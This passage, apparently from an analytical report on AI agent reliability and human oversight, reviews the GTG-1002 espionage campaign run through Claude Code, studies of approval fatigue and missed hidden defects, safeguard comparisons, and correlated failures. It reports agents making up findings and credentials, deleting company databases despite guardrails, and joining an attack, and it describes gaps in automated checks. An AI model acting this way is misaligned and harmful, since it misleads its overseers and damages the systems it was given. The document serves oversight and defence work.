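A person can make up for an agent's weaknesses, including when the agent is being used to do harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

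Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In the report's two examples of this division, the model worked for one to six hours at a stage and the operator for two to 20 minutes. The group's software also split the work into small tasks and tracked progress, so the model didn't have to coordinate the whole campaign unaided.

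Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If an agent lacks a verifier and reports success whether or not it has succeeded, a person has to check each claim to know which attempts to build on.

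The report doesn't explain why most of the intrusions failed, so readers can't tell whether the model slipped at random or met the same obstacle each time. Anthropic could see only how its own model was used, though it thinks other leading models probably behave similarly. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher quoted in an AI Incident Database article, said the attackers were not "inventing something new". The model is more than a year old, and newer ones have completed AISI's simulated attacks without such help.

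The campaign still weakens the safety-margin argument, which is usually made about agents working alone. A few minutes of expert judgement at the right points may be enough to get an agent past a planning gap that would stop it every time without help.

### How often supervisors catch errors

Many companies rely on people to catch their agents' mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

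The largest test of such supervision comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its Claude Code used to ask users to approve each risky command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared human approval with an automated check. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

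The testers had nothing to lose because they were not working on their own projects, so people probably do better with their own data. But ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that they review few of them carefully. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may reject many of those plans because of taste rather than danger, but the rejections suggest that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

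In the published counts, the human testers added little to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The testers and the check evidently tended to catch the same obvious dangers, so together they still missed about 10%.

People are much better at catching an agent's failures when they are visible. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 participants supervise a coding agent on Python tasks. The agent produced correct code, code that passed the available checks but had a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and those who missed them were often highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

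In an earlier set of 12 interviews, some users said they had stopped checking the agent's work once it had proved reliable. One started again only after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist. As agents improve and errors become rarer, users may therefore supervise them less attentively.

This is a serious problem for long runs, because most failed runs in TRAVERSE ended on a step that looked correct. A supervisor who reads only the last step or the final summary will often accept failed work. Passing tests can also mislead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee of correct code because the agent's code is hard to review.

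How much review an agent needs depends on more than its success rate. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. One likely reason is that some systems give better signs of which results need review.

### Matching safeguards to the type of failure

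A supervisor can find a systematic failure by testing the situations in which it occurs. If an agent makes an error on 90% of runs in some situation, two test runs of that situation will reveal it 99% of the time. The supervisor can then block that error. In DMAIC-Bench, for example, the scaffold could block an analysis after the check it depends on has failed.

Testing is much less useful against rare random slips. A supervisor needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in a thousand runs. Even then, the next slip may delete something else in a different way. A supervisor who can't predict the slip has to limit the damage by restricting the agent's permissions, keeping backups out of its reach and delaying irreversible actions.

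After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. Abdelwahab sums up the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, took a similar approach after a Claude Code agent deleted the platform's database. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, he added backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, and changed nothing about the agent.

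The table compares safeguards using the rates from Anthropic's experiment. It assumes that the owner notices 95% of wrongful deletions within 48 hours, whichever other safeguard is in place.

| Safeguard | Permanent losses per 100 dangerous commands |
|---|---|
| Human approval of every command | 86 |
| Automated check | 11 |
| Automated check and human approval | 10 |
| 48-hour delay | 5 |
| Automated check and 48-hour delay | fewer than 1 |

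The delay works well here because nobody has to recognise the danger in advance. But it works only for actions that can wait. Nobody can recall an email that a customer has read or a secret that has leaked, and recovering the PocketOS database didn't undo the outage.

Requiring approval for actions like these still makes sense if requests are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to Darwin AI, a software vendor, the paper estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. If people had to approve only those, they would see one request for every 125 actions, which is few enough that they might read each one. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

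It is hard to know which actions are irreversible. At Railway, the same deletion could be undone when made on the website but was permanent when made through the programming interface. Automated checks can also be inconsistent. When Cursor ran its action-checking classifier repeatedly on the same cases, some decisions changed between runs, so the company tightened the classifier until it was more consistent.

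### The same error in a thousand places

Systematic errors are easier to find and block, but they can do more damage at once if many copies of an agent share them. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents built on the same model. If each company independently has a 1% chance of losing its database in a given month, about ten will lose one, and the chance that more than 30 do is less than one in a million. Now suppose the agents never slip at random, but all misread a certain change in a cloud provider's software that has a 1% chance of happening each month. The expected loss is still ten databases a month, but when the change happens, all 1,000 companies lose their databases.

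The second case is probably worse, even though the average is the same. A cloud provider that can restore ten databases by hand may not be able to restore a thousand, and customers can't switch to a competitor that failed the same day. Companies would also have little warning, because the agents' records would look perfect until the change came.

Copies could plausibly agree like this, given that many of the agents on the shared message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Using different models would only reduce the risk, because they also share some errors.

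A shared safeguard can fail in the same way. An automated check that consistently misses a certain kind of dangerous command will miss it for every customer, and an attacker who finds the gap can use it repeatedly. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research look for such gaps with artificial attacks, and reports that strengthening the check reduced the share of these attacks it missed from 12% to 7%.

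A developer can limit correlated damage by releasing a new model to a small group of users first, so that an error common to all copies appears while few are in use. This works for errors the model makes in ordinary use, but not for errors triggered by a later change outside the model, because by then every customer has the same model.
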